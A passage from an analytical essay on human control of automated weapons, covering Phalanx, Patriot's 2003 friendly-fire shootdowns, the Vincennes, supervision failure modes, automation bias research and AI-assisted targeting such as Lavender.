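The gun has its own radar and computer. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it searches for, detects and tracks targets, evaluates the threat, fires, and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, without help from the ship's other systems. The U.S. Navy describes it as the only close-in weapon in service that can do all of this by itself. The crew can override it manually.

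Horowitz writes that a person normally controls Phalanx directly. If more threats come in than a person can track and engage, the operator can switch the gun to an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could.

Before the switch, the operator decides whether the gun should fire at a particular object. Switching lets the gun fire at anything that meets its criteria until someone switches it back. The operator thus chooses the start time and the place, since the gun is bolted to the ship, and activates a target profile that other people wrote. Switching does not determine whether any particular object is a missile. The operator may already have determined that from the radar, or may not have seen the object at all.

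Leaving the gun off can also be fatal. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. According to Military Machine's *Phalanx CIWS*, an article on a weapons website, the ship had a working Phalanx that nobody had switched to engage, and the Navy afterwards required crews to keep the gun in automatic mode in combat zones. If the article is right about the rule, much of the decision moves from the operator to whoever wrote the rule and whoever sent the ship into the zone. The rule fits poorly with Horowitz's account, in which the operator switches to automatic when there are too many threats, though practice may differ between peacetime and combat.

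C-RAM, a base-defence gun, shows that a fast gun does not always need an automatic mode, because its operator certifies each incoming round. Its users often fire it near airfields, with friendly aircraft overhead. Scharre explains that the software draws a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft and keeps the gun from firing there. The operator also checks that no friendly aircraft is in the way before certifying the round. Scharre thinks the software can track the aircraft more reliably than people could, while the person is there for situations nobody planned for.

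This arrangement works because the operator only has to confirm one or two simple facts. It would not work if the operator had less than about a second. For example, some armoured vehicles carry systems that shoot down anti-tank rockets. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at, say, 250 metres per second arrives in 0.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to approve or veto a shot. The crew control such a system only by choosing when to turn it on.

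*Warfare*, the reference entry that classes Phalanx as out of the loop, calls the difference between being on the loop and out of it one of degree. One way to measure the degree is by how much time the supervisor has to intervene. The same person with the same switch may have time to override the weapon when a slow drone approaches from far away, but not when a supersonic missile appears over the horizon.

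### What crews did in the Red Sea

From late 2023, the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, fired missiles and drones at merchant ships and warships in the Red Sea. Some of the few public figures on how much time crews have to respond come from a February 2024 CBS television report on the fighting, printed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*.

Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, the deputy commander of US forces in the Middle East, said that a Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile travels at about 3,000 miles an hour (roughly 1,300 metres per second). He said a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot it down. Commander Justin Smith, the captain of the destroyer *Mason*, said his crew could see such a missile when it was one to two minutes away, and confirmed that he had 9 to 15 seconds to decide.

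At that speed, a missile covers about 80 to 160 kilometres in one to two minutes. A ballistic missile flies high, so radar can detect it from much further away than a missile that skims the sea. Even so, the captain gets only a small part of the time between detection and impact. The rest presumably goes to tracking and identifying the missile, informing the captain, and the interceptor's flight.

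The report nevertheless describes people in the ship's combat information centre making the decision to fire an interceptor. By then, four American warships, including the *Mason*, had shot down more than a dozen ballistic missiles. So a deadline of about 10 seconds does not by itself force a crew to hand the decision to a machine.

The crews had some advantages. According to Military Times, they had mostly faced one or two targets at a time, and an expert told the paper that the Houthi weapons did not seem to be very high-performance. An object coming from Yemen at several times the speed of sound is also fairly easy to identify, because airliners do not fly that fast. Deciding in 10 seconds whether a slow aircraft was hostile would be much harder. The captain was also stating how long he has to decide, and his figure does not measure how well people decide in that time.

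On January 30, 2024, the destroyer *Gravely* used Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile about a mile away, the gun's first use in the Red Sea fighting, according to Lendon in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. Tollast (2024) reports in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* that Houthi cruise missiles fly at about 1,100 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the missile was about 5 seconds from the ship. According to TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more, which would have left at least about 42 seconds before impact.

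Army Recognition's *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System proves critical efficiency in shielding U.S. warships*, a trade press article, reports that the *Gravely*'s gun "activated autonomously". This suggests that the gun was in automatic mode, which someone on board would have selected earlier. But the phrase is too loose to establish when anyone selected that mode or whether a sailor was watching the missile on a screen when the gun fired. The crew may have known about the missile well before it came within the gun's range, in which case they had more time to act than the gun did.

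Crews can sometimes also prepare before a missile appears. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group, said that his ships would detect a Houthi reconnaissance drone and an attack would follow 5 or 10 minutes later. He inferred that the Houthis were using the drones to aim. A crew that spots the drone can't yet decide about a particular missile, but it has minutes to do much of the work that decision would require, by checking what aircraft and ships are nearby, agreeing on what to do, and choosing a mode.

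### Stopping a weapon that has gone wrong

A supervisor who fails to prevent one mistaken attack may still prevent the next. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a faulty system can do before someone corrects it or it stops by itself. He points out that supervisors often don't realise anything is wrong until after the first failure, so they are mostly useful for limiting the damage.

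Suppose a weapon has begun to attack the wrong things. After the first mistake:

**Further engagements = firing rate × time to notice, decide and switch off**

If the weapon attacks an object every 5 seconds and the crew need 30 seconds to stop it, it attacks six more objects. If it attacks once every two minutes, they will probably stop it before the second attack. Twenty weapons with the same fault, each attacking every 5 seconds, would make 120 more attacks in those 30 seconds, assuming they had enough ammunition and targets and one command stopped them all.

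A weapon that fires very fast may run out of ammunition before anyone reacts. Phalanx holds 1,550 rounds and fires 4,500 a minute, according to the reference page *MK-15 Phalanx*, so it would empty its magazine after about 21 seconds of continuous fire. Scharre compares an autonomous weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets to a runaway gun. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) describes a runaway gun as a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. If a weapon carries few munitions, that limit may protect people better than the supervisor does.

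The 30 seconds in the example could easily be too low. A gun that mistakes an airliner for a missile will report a destroyed missile, so the crew have to learn of the error from some other source. People operating other complicated machines have sometimes taken much longer than 30 seconds to identify a problem. Scharre recounts that in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. On Apollo 13, the astronauts and ground controllers took 17 minutes to find out what was causing their strange instrument readings.

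In peacetime, a sailor has an easier task than a reactor's operators, who have to find the fault because the reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. The sailor only has to turn off the gun, and can do that without knowing why it fired. During an attack, turning off the gun may let the next missile through, so the sailor first has to judge whether the gun is malfunctioning or responding correctly to a threat the sailor hasn't seen. That judgement takes time, during which the gun keeps firing.

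Requiring approval for each engagement avoids most of the problem. The weapon waits after each shot, so a crew that suspects a fault only has to withhold the next approval. Scharre likens the human to a circuit breaker that keeps one failure from leading to many. He thinks this is why the Patriot missile crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 did not shoot down more.

A person may be able to stop even a weapon already in flight if they have a clear picture and a working link. Scharre cites an American attack in Serbia on April 17, 1999, in which the crew of an F-15E guided a bomb, using the camera in its nose, towards the reported position of a radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. A later review of the video found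 the outline of a church and nothing anyone could positively identify as a radar.

The officer noticed, understood, decided and acted within about nine seconds. He was already watching the screen, had only one bomb to think about, and was steering it himself. Someone supervising twenty bombs would probably not have been looking at that screen.

### When the link fails

An override works only if a command can reach the weapon. On a ship, wires connect the console to the gun, and if the console fails, a sailor can go and cut the power. Scharre notes that the supervised weapons in use in 2016 were all on occupied ships, bases or vehicles, where people had this kind of physical access. Someone who supervises a distant drone has only a radio link and software. The link adds a delay, which leaves the supervisor less time to intervene, and the enemy can jam it. An enemy who hacks the drone to make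 it attack the wrong targets may also, through the same intrusion, make it ignore commands to stop.

If the link goes down, the supervisor cannot switch the weapon off until the link is restored, even if they have been trained to react faster. The number of further engagements during the outage depends only on how many targets the weapon finds, how much ammunition it has, and how long it can keep operating.

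Scharre applies this to weapons that attack radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes and searches a small area around a radar that the crew already know of or suspect. If its seeker makes a mistake, the crew can decide not to fire another. The Harpy flies for more than two and a half hours. Its operators can also stop launching more, but they may be unable to call back the ones in the air. Each Harpy can make only one mistaken attack. A reusable drone that carried several missiles and chose which radars to attack could repeat the same mistake until it ran out of missiles. Nobody had announced such a drone when Scharre wrote.

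What happens after a link fails depends on instructions that people programmed beforehand. Scharre distinguishes three policies for an uncrewed vehicle:

- **Fail-safe.** The vehicle attacks only targets that people authorised before the link failed, and does not use lethal force to defend itself.
- **Fail-dangerous.** It attacks only authorised targets, but may use limited lethal force in self-defence.
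- **Fail-deadly.** It may also attack new targets that it finds by itself.

Under the last policy, jamming turns a supervised weapon into one with humans out of the loop, possibly mid-mission. The label "human on the loop" is accurate for such a weapon only while its radio link works. Fail-safe is better, but it doesn't restore the override either. The vehicle can still attack a building that someone approved as a target an hour earlier, and the supervisor can't call off the attack if a family has since moved in.

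Armed forces have reason to dislike fail-safe weapons, since an enemy with a jammer can stop the weapons from attacking anything new. But jamming doesn't necessarily block all communication. Scharre suggests that a person in a nearby vehicle could approve targets over a short-range link that resists jamming, and that sending a small image and a yes or no doesn't take much bandwidth. This would keep someone in the loop for many attacks, as long as the person can get close enough without being killed.

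The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, an essay by Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, accepts that states will probably field weapons that operate without human input, but calls for command pathways that let people step back in. They write that no responsible commander wants a weapon that he or she cannot at least "turn off". That requirement is sound for a weapon its operators can still contact. But if armies want a weapon precisely because it works without a communications link, an off switch that needs the link would not work once the link was lost, and the weapon would need a timer set before launch instead.

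### Escalation between autonomous systems

If both sides use automatic weapons, the weapons may respond to each other before anyone on either side understands what is happening.

Scharre's main analogy is the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes. American regulators concluded that an automated program had taken 20 minutes to make a large sale that would normally take several hours, and that high-speed trading programs then reacted to it and to each other. Researchers and other parts of the government have since disputed that account, and prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market. On most accounts, automated trading at least made the crash worse.

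Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when a price moves too fast. They tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. A 2018 article in Foreign Policy warned of a "flash war" and pointed out that battlefields have no circuit breakers. Scharre's study also notes that war has no referee who can call a time-out.

In a hypothetical case, two hostile patrols of uncrewed boats meet at sea, and each boat returns fire within two seconds. One boat mistakes a buoy moving in the waves for a torpedo and fires. If the supervisors on shore need 30 seconds to notice and stop their boats, there is time for about 15 rounds of fire. Even a quick and sensible supervisor has a reason to hesitate, because stopping first leaves their own boats defenceless unless the other side stops too.

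Scharre adds that an autonomous weapon could start the fighting. The Harpy can't return after launch, so whoever launches one has already decided to use force. But a reusable armed drone could patrol during a crisis, before anyone has decided to fight. If it attacked an enemy radar, it could start a war its government was trying to avoid, even if it had identified the radar correctly.

The tests that make one weapon fairly predictable don't help much in predicting how opposing weapons will interact, because neither side will share its software with the other. EFF, the digital rights organisation, considers the interactions between opposing nations' military AI systems impossible to model, and sees them as one of the greatest risks of military AI. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020) argues that autonomous weapons are likely to make a future confrontation between the United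 States and Russia less stable.

The comparison with markets overstates the danger in one way. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second from anywhere, but ships and aircraft have to be within range of each other, missiles take time to arrive, and magazines run out. An automatic exchange of fire would therefore probably be limited to the forces already in contact unless people sent more. The comparison also understates the danger, because stock exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades after the 2010 crash, but the sinking of a ship can't be reversed. No known war has begun this way, and estimates of how likely it is are guesses.

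People with more time have stopped an escalation. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite sensors. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. But Petrov had minutes to decide, while the two supervisors on shore would have had two seconds before the first return shot.

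### Switching to automatic is a human decision

Horowitz thinks the speed of a gun like Phalanx doesn't remove human judgement. A commander has authorised its use to protect the ship, and an operator has switched it to automatic. On this view, it matters little that nobody can react as fast as the gun afterwards, because people decided to use it while they still had time.

In some cases, a crew that switches a gun to automatic has in effect already decided what it will shoot. Suppose the crew see six missiles on radar, check that no aircraft or other ship is in the way, switch the gun to automatic, and switch it back two minutes later. Nothing relevant to their decision to shoot down those six missiles changes before the gun fires, so approving each shot separately would only add delay.

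They had hardly any choice, since they would have died if they hadn't switched, but that doesn't show they lacked control. A driver who brakes for a child has hardly any choice either, and still controls the car.

Now suppose the ship spends a week in a busy strait with the gun in automatic mode because a standing rule requires it. The person who turned the switch on Monday knew nothing about the helicopter that approaches on Thursday. That person is in the same position as someone who launched a weapon to search the strait for a week. To have any control, both need a narrow target profile and good reason to think that nothing harmless will match it. A watchful crew can make up for what the person on Monday didn't know if they have enough time to stop the gun, but otherwise their presence adds little.

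The safety of a gun like Phalanx may depend more on its surroundings than on its crew. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, writes that neither Phalanx nor the anti-personnel mine can meaningfully tell a lawful target from a civilian, yet many countries have banned the mine and hardly anyone objects to the gun. He attributes the difference to where they are used. Almost nothing except an attacking missile flies fast and low towards a warship at sea, but civilians as well as soldiers may walk across a mined field.

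Corn's explanation holds less well as the range of targets grows. The current version of Phalanx has a camera and heat sensor, and the U.S. Navy lists small fast boats, helicopters and drones among its targets. A fast boat heading for a destroyer may be carrying explosives, or a family that has not noticed the warship. If the crew notice it 5 kilometres away, travelling at 20 metres per second, and must stop it before it is 1 kilometre away, they have more than three minutes to look at it, call it on the radio and fire a warning shot. If they had set the gun to engage boats automatically, a person would still have switched it on, but that person would have given up a decision the crew had plenty of time to make.

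## How well people judge when they supervise fast systems

According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a supervisor needs situational awareness (an up-to-date grasp of what is going on), enough time and a way to intervene. If a destroyer's crew has more than three minutes to watch a fast boat approach and a switch that stops the gun, they still have to work out that the people on the boat are a family. The ICRC adds that supervision is "not a panacea", partly because operators may lack situational awareness or trust the machine too much.

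### Trust, boredom and losing the picture

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The legal scholar Antonio Coco distinguishes it from complacency, in which trust in the machine makes people less watchful. Suppose one screen labels an aircraft as a missile while another shows it flying far too slowly to be one. An officer with automation bias sees the speed but still believes the label, while a complacent officer doesn't look at the speed.

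Attention also fades when nothing happens. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls a general asking how to get soldiers to be vigilant at the right moment during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He answered that nobody can expect people to stay alert for long periods in which nothing unusual occurs.

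The minute of panic comes from losing track of what the system is doing. Someone who only monitors a process has to work out its state from the displays before deciding whether to step in, whereas someone who runs it by hand already knows its state, having just changed it. Hawley adds that people who monitor gradually lose the skill of doing the job themselves, so automation often means that operators need more training, although armies tend to assume they need less.

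An unreliable aid can make people miss more problems than they would without it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft. Some had a computer that was usually, but not always, right in prompting them when a gauge needed attention. When it failed to prompt them, these students missed about 41 percent of the events, compared with about 3 percent for students who had only the gauges.

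Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, found a similar effect with an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Sharkey (2018) reports in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* that operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation were significantly less accurate when that recommendation was wrong.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most prone to automation bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A soldier who has taken a short course on AI might therefore be more likely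 to over-rely on it than one who has taken none. But the participants were members of the public, and many people have used AI much more since then.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues added time pressure and a decision to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of images of enemies and civilians, then had to identify one of them as an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participants chose whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot disagreed with them at random, but when it did, they changed their answer in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

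Untrained people looking at deliberately difficult images had some reason to take advice, and nobody would die if they were wrong. A crew that knew how often its equipment made mistakes might do better, but the Army had taught the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust their equipment.

### Quick reasoning at the controls

Sharkey, who chairs a group of academics campaigning for robot arms control, explains such errors by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning. People do routine things, like riding a bicycle, quickly and automatically. Deliberate reasoning is slower and takes attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it.

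People judge targets badly when they reason automatically. They settle on one answer without doubting it. They make a story out of fragments, so men loading rakes onto a lorry can seem to be loading rifles. They tend to believe suggestions, including a computer's. They also don't ask what evidence is missing, so a man firing a rifle at a wolf among his goats can look like a fighter to someone who hasn't seen the wolf.

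Sharkey uses this to rank five ways of dividing the work between a person and a program.

| What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|
| Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal, if the person knows the situation and can stop the attack |
| Chooses from a list of targets that the program provides | Acceptable only with enough time and attention to assess each one |
| Approves a target that the program has selected | Unacceptable, because of automation bias |
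| Has a limited time to veto the program's attack | Unacceptable, because the attack goes ahead if the person is unsure |
| Nothing, because the program selects and attacks | Unacceptable |

The ranking seems too strict about approval. The operator of C-RAM, the base-defence gun, approves firing at incoming rounds that the software has picked out, but also checks for friendly aircraft, so the approval adds a safeguard. Sharkey's objection applies much more strongly to someone who can only review the evidence the machine has already used.

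### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where many more things can be confused with a missile. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

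The Army changed its practice after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Ballistic missiles leave too little time for an operator to manage every step. Hawley thinks the experience made the Army complacent. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the risks of automation in air defence, and says his arguments for caution had no effect.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a US Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles as a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that the crew's radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The Tornado's transponder,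 which should have identified it as friendly, did not reply to Patriot's signal. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Its officials blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification. The British inquiry listed many more causes, and Caplin (2004), the defence minister who reported it to Parliament, said no single one was to blame.

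Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, to cover the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and knew little about what else was in the air. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not taught them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

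A minute was enough time for the crew to check the symbol, but they had very little to check it against. Patriot's missile classification already relied partly on the aircraft's silent transponder, so the silence couldn't independently confirm the classification. A call from someone who knew that two Tornados were flying home would have helped the crew more than another minute at the same screen.

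Commanders then wanted another check before any Patriot fired. Hawley writes that batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On April 2, electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Near the supposed target, the missile switched on its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

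The official account differs. According to a 2004 news report in the AI Incident Database, Central Command found that a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and that a second group of people, at the air-defence coordination centre, then repeated the machine's mistake by designating the jet's path as a missile track.

In Hawley's version, nobody decided to shoot. The director could have prevented the death only by aborting the missile in flight. An Army board thought the director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that a judgement made with hindsight. The standby order was meant to put a person back in control, but the person who used it misunderstood what it would do, much as the crew of the *John S. McCain* lost track of which station was steering.

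Sharkey cites both shootdowns as examples of what happens when people have only a short time to veto an attack, but neither fits well. In the first, the crew launched the missile themselves, according to the British inquiry. In the second, the director didn't realise there was an attack to veto.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, also reviewed Patriot's successes. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. Those two still made up nearly a fifth of its eleven engagements, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. A crew that trusted every alarm would miss this problem, which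 also arises in the example of one tank among hundreds of tractors.

The board found that the main transponder system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that Patriot, airborne radar planes and Aegis ships did not reliably share what they detected. It also blamed Patriot's largely automatic operation, which was designed for heavy missile attacks, and recommended giving operators more control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing acknowledging that 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

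In Hawley's account, after the second accident the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This was human control exercised from outside the crews.

The Army has since accepted that Patriot can be wrong, and teaches trainees to question its classifications. Hawley reports that crews still make the same sorts of mistakes in tests, particularly when something unscripted happens. In his view, a system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the crew is formally allowed to do.

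### The *Vincennes*

In the Tornado case, the machine was wrong and the crew believed it. On July 3, 1988, however, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* misread accurate data and shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board.

In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviews the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry in detail. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down the airliner. One of its two gun mounts was out of action, so it was turning hard at high speed to aim the other. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack around July 4, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, where military and civilian aircraft shared an airfield.

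The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late and headed towards the ship. It was in the air for seven minutes. When Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat, he had less than five minutes to decide. The aircraft was getting five or six miles closer every minute and did not answer repeated radio warnings.

Soon after the airliner took off, a sailor read a military transponder code that Iranian F-14s were known to use, and announced an F-14. The airliner wasn't sending that code. The equipment received replies from one area at a time and didn't follow a moving aircraft unless the operator adjusted it, so it may have still been set to the airfield and picked up another plane's code. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label.

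The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. Aegis had measured the altitude correctly, and the reports reaching Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a sailor began to report that it was descending, as an attacker might. Three others in the room agreed, though possibly not independently. Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, though the airliner was above 13,000 feet and climbing.

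Fogarty concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The sailors were expecting an attack and interpreted the numbers as signs of one. Sharkey describes a similar error, in which people under pressure invent intentions, but in this case no machine had suggested the wrong answer.

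Crowe found the altitude mistake the most puzzling of the errors, but doubted that any of them changed the outcome. Without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe put most of the blame on Iran, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that nobody would face disciplinary action.

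Crowe had an interest in defending the Navy, but if he was right about the outcome, Rogers would probably have fired even with a correct altitude, which is more troubling than the misreading. To hold fire, Rogers needed evidence that the aircraft wasn't hostile, and the airliner's crew, who never replied, didn't supply any. People can watch a screen carefully and still do little to protect anyone if their rules require them to fire whenever they are unsure.

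Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that people still had to identify the type of aircraft. He nevertheless recommended changing the system's displays. The crew had to work out from changing numbers whether an aircraft was climbing, which made their error easier to make. He wanted the large screen to show "ascending" or "descending".

Better displays have not ended such accidents. On December 22, 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification partly to insufficient joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not press their concerns hard enough when something seemed wrong. On the *Vincennes*, too, someone had raised the right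 possibility, but the team carried on.

### When a person approves every strike

Decision-support systems keep a person formally in the loop, even if that person has handed over their will to the software, as Wood warns.

The best-known example is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

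At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. A reviewer who checks that the target is a man can catch the software picking out a woman, but would miss the more likely mistake of a man with no role in an armed group, picked out perhaps because he has a militant's name or old phone.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The military's account and the officers' account conflict about what the software was for. They conflict less than they seem to about how targets were reviewed, because some officers could have spent only 20 seconds on a target even if the rules required an independent examination. The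 officers were anonymous, and outsiders have no records showing how many targets got so short a review.

Less is public about the American strikes on Iran in 2026. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, write that the strikes "reportedly were based on AI-enabled target selection", and that reports credited this with letting the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time. There were also reports of civilian casualties. Davidovic writes that the war revealed how widely the US military uses large language models. These reports don't establish that software chose any particular target wrongly, or how long the people who approved the targets looked at them.

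When software produces more targets, reviewers have less time for each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 officers each spend 12 hours a day reviewing targets. If the software produces 1,000 targets a day, each gets about 14 minutes. If a better program produces 10,000, each gets less than a minute and a half. The review becomes shorter even though nobody chose to shorten it and a person must still approve every strike.

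Agents built on language models could also change what the reviewers see. Davidovic points out that such an agent can decide which sensors to use, when it has enough evidence and when to consult a person. In her example, a commander says that one of several trucks may hold a hostage. The agent compares the camera feeds, finds some blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and gives a probable answer. An officer with plenty of time can question that answer, but may not know about a camera the agent didn't use. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

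Public opinion gives governments a reason to keep a person approving strikes, even if that person adds little. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, and in every country fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI. The survey measured people's preferences, which a 20-second human approval might satisfy on paper.

### Certifying the weapon or giving people more time

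In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings argues that putting people under time pressure, with too much information and lives at stake, is "very far from meaningful human control", a conclusion that campaigners for such control find hard to accept. She would rather have people certify a weapon before anyone uses it.

One of her examples is from northern Iraq in April 1994. Two American F-15s were enforcing a no-fly zone when their pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on an American radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but a different controller on the same plane was talking to the fighters. One investigation counted 130 human errors. Trained people had full control of the weapons, with no autonomous system involved.

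Cummings proposes certification at two levels. A senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Separately, tests must show that the weapon can identify and engage such targets better than people could in similar circumstances, and that it has safeguards against hacking. She thinks the Tomahawk already passes for fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings. In 2019 she thought that computer vision was far too unreliable for moving or unexpected targets, and that people had to stay in control for the time being. She conceded that engineers did not yet know how to test learning systems for conditions nobody had foreseen.

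Another of her cases is a problem for both sides. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The bomb hit the location the planners had specified, but they had meant to hit a warehouse about 500 yards away, and neither they nor their reviewers noticed that the coordinates were wrong. Planners usually have days or weeks for a target like this, so time alone does not guarantee good judgement. But the error was also a failure of the first kind of certification, which is done by people.

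Sharkey wants to remove the time pressure instead. He would require a commander to know the target area at the time of the attack, be able to notice changes, and have time to deliberate and a quick way to call the attack off. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts reach a similar view in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air-defence systems that discusses both the Patriot and the *Vincennes*. They argue that decades of automation have left operators with a minimal role in specific targeting decisions, and that governments now treat this as normal. They say operators must understand the situation, know how the system works and where it is weak, and be able to scrutinise its output instead of trusting it.

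The Tornado inquiry gives Sharkey, Bode and Watts some of their best evidence, because a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, though it would have been dangerous if the symbol had been right. After the second shootdown, the Air Force's rule gave people more control over every Patriot launch, but Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission to fire. He thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky no more missiles came. Although he is pessimistic about supervision, he accepts a high degree of automation against a saturation attack.

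Certification would have revealed Patriot's dangerous weakness only if the tests had covered the right conditions. Patriot would have done very well in a test of whether it could stop ballistic missiles, as it did in the war. The weakness appeared among thousands of friendly flights, with a broken transponder, missing codes and a crew cut off from headquarters. Testers could have included those conditions, and Hawley says that some of the same kinds of incident had occurred in operational tests before the war. The Army had more than a decade to act on his warning before the crew who fired at the Tornado had to decide within a minute.

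## Whether the decision to deploy carries responsibility

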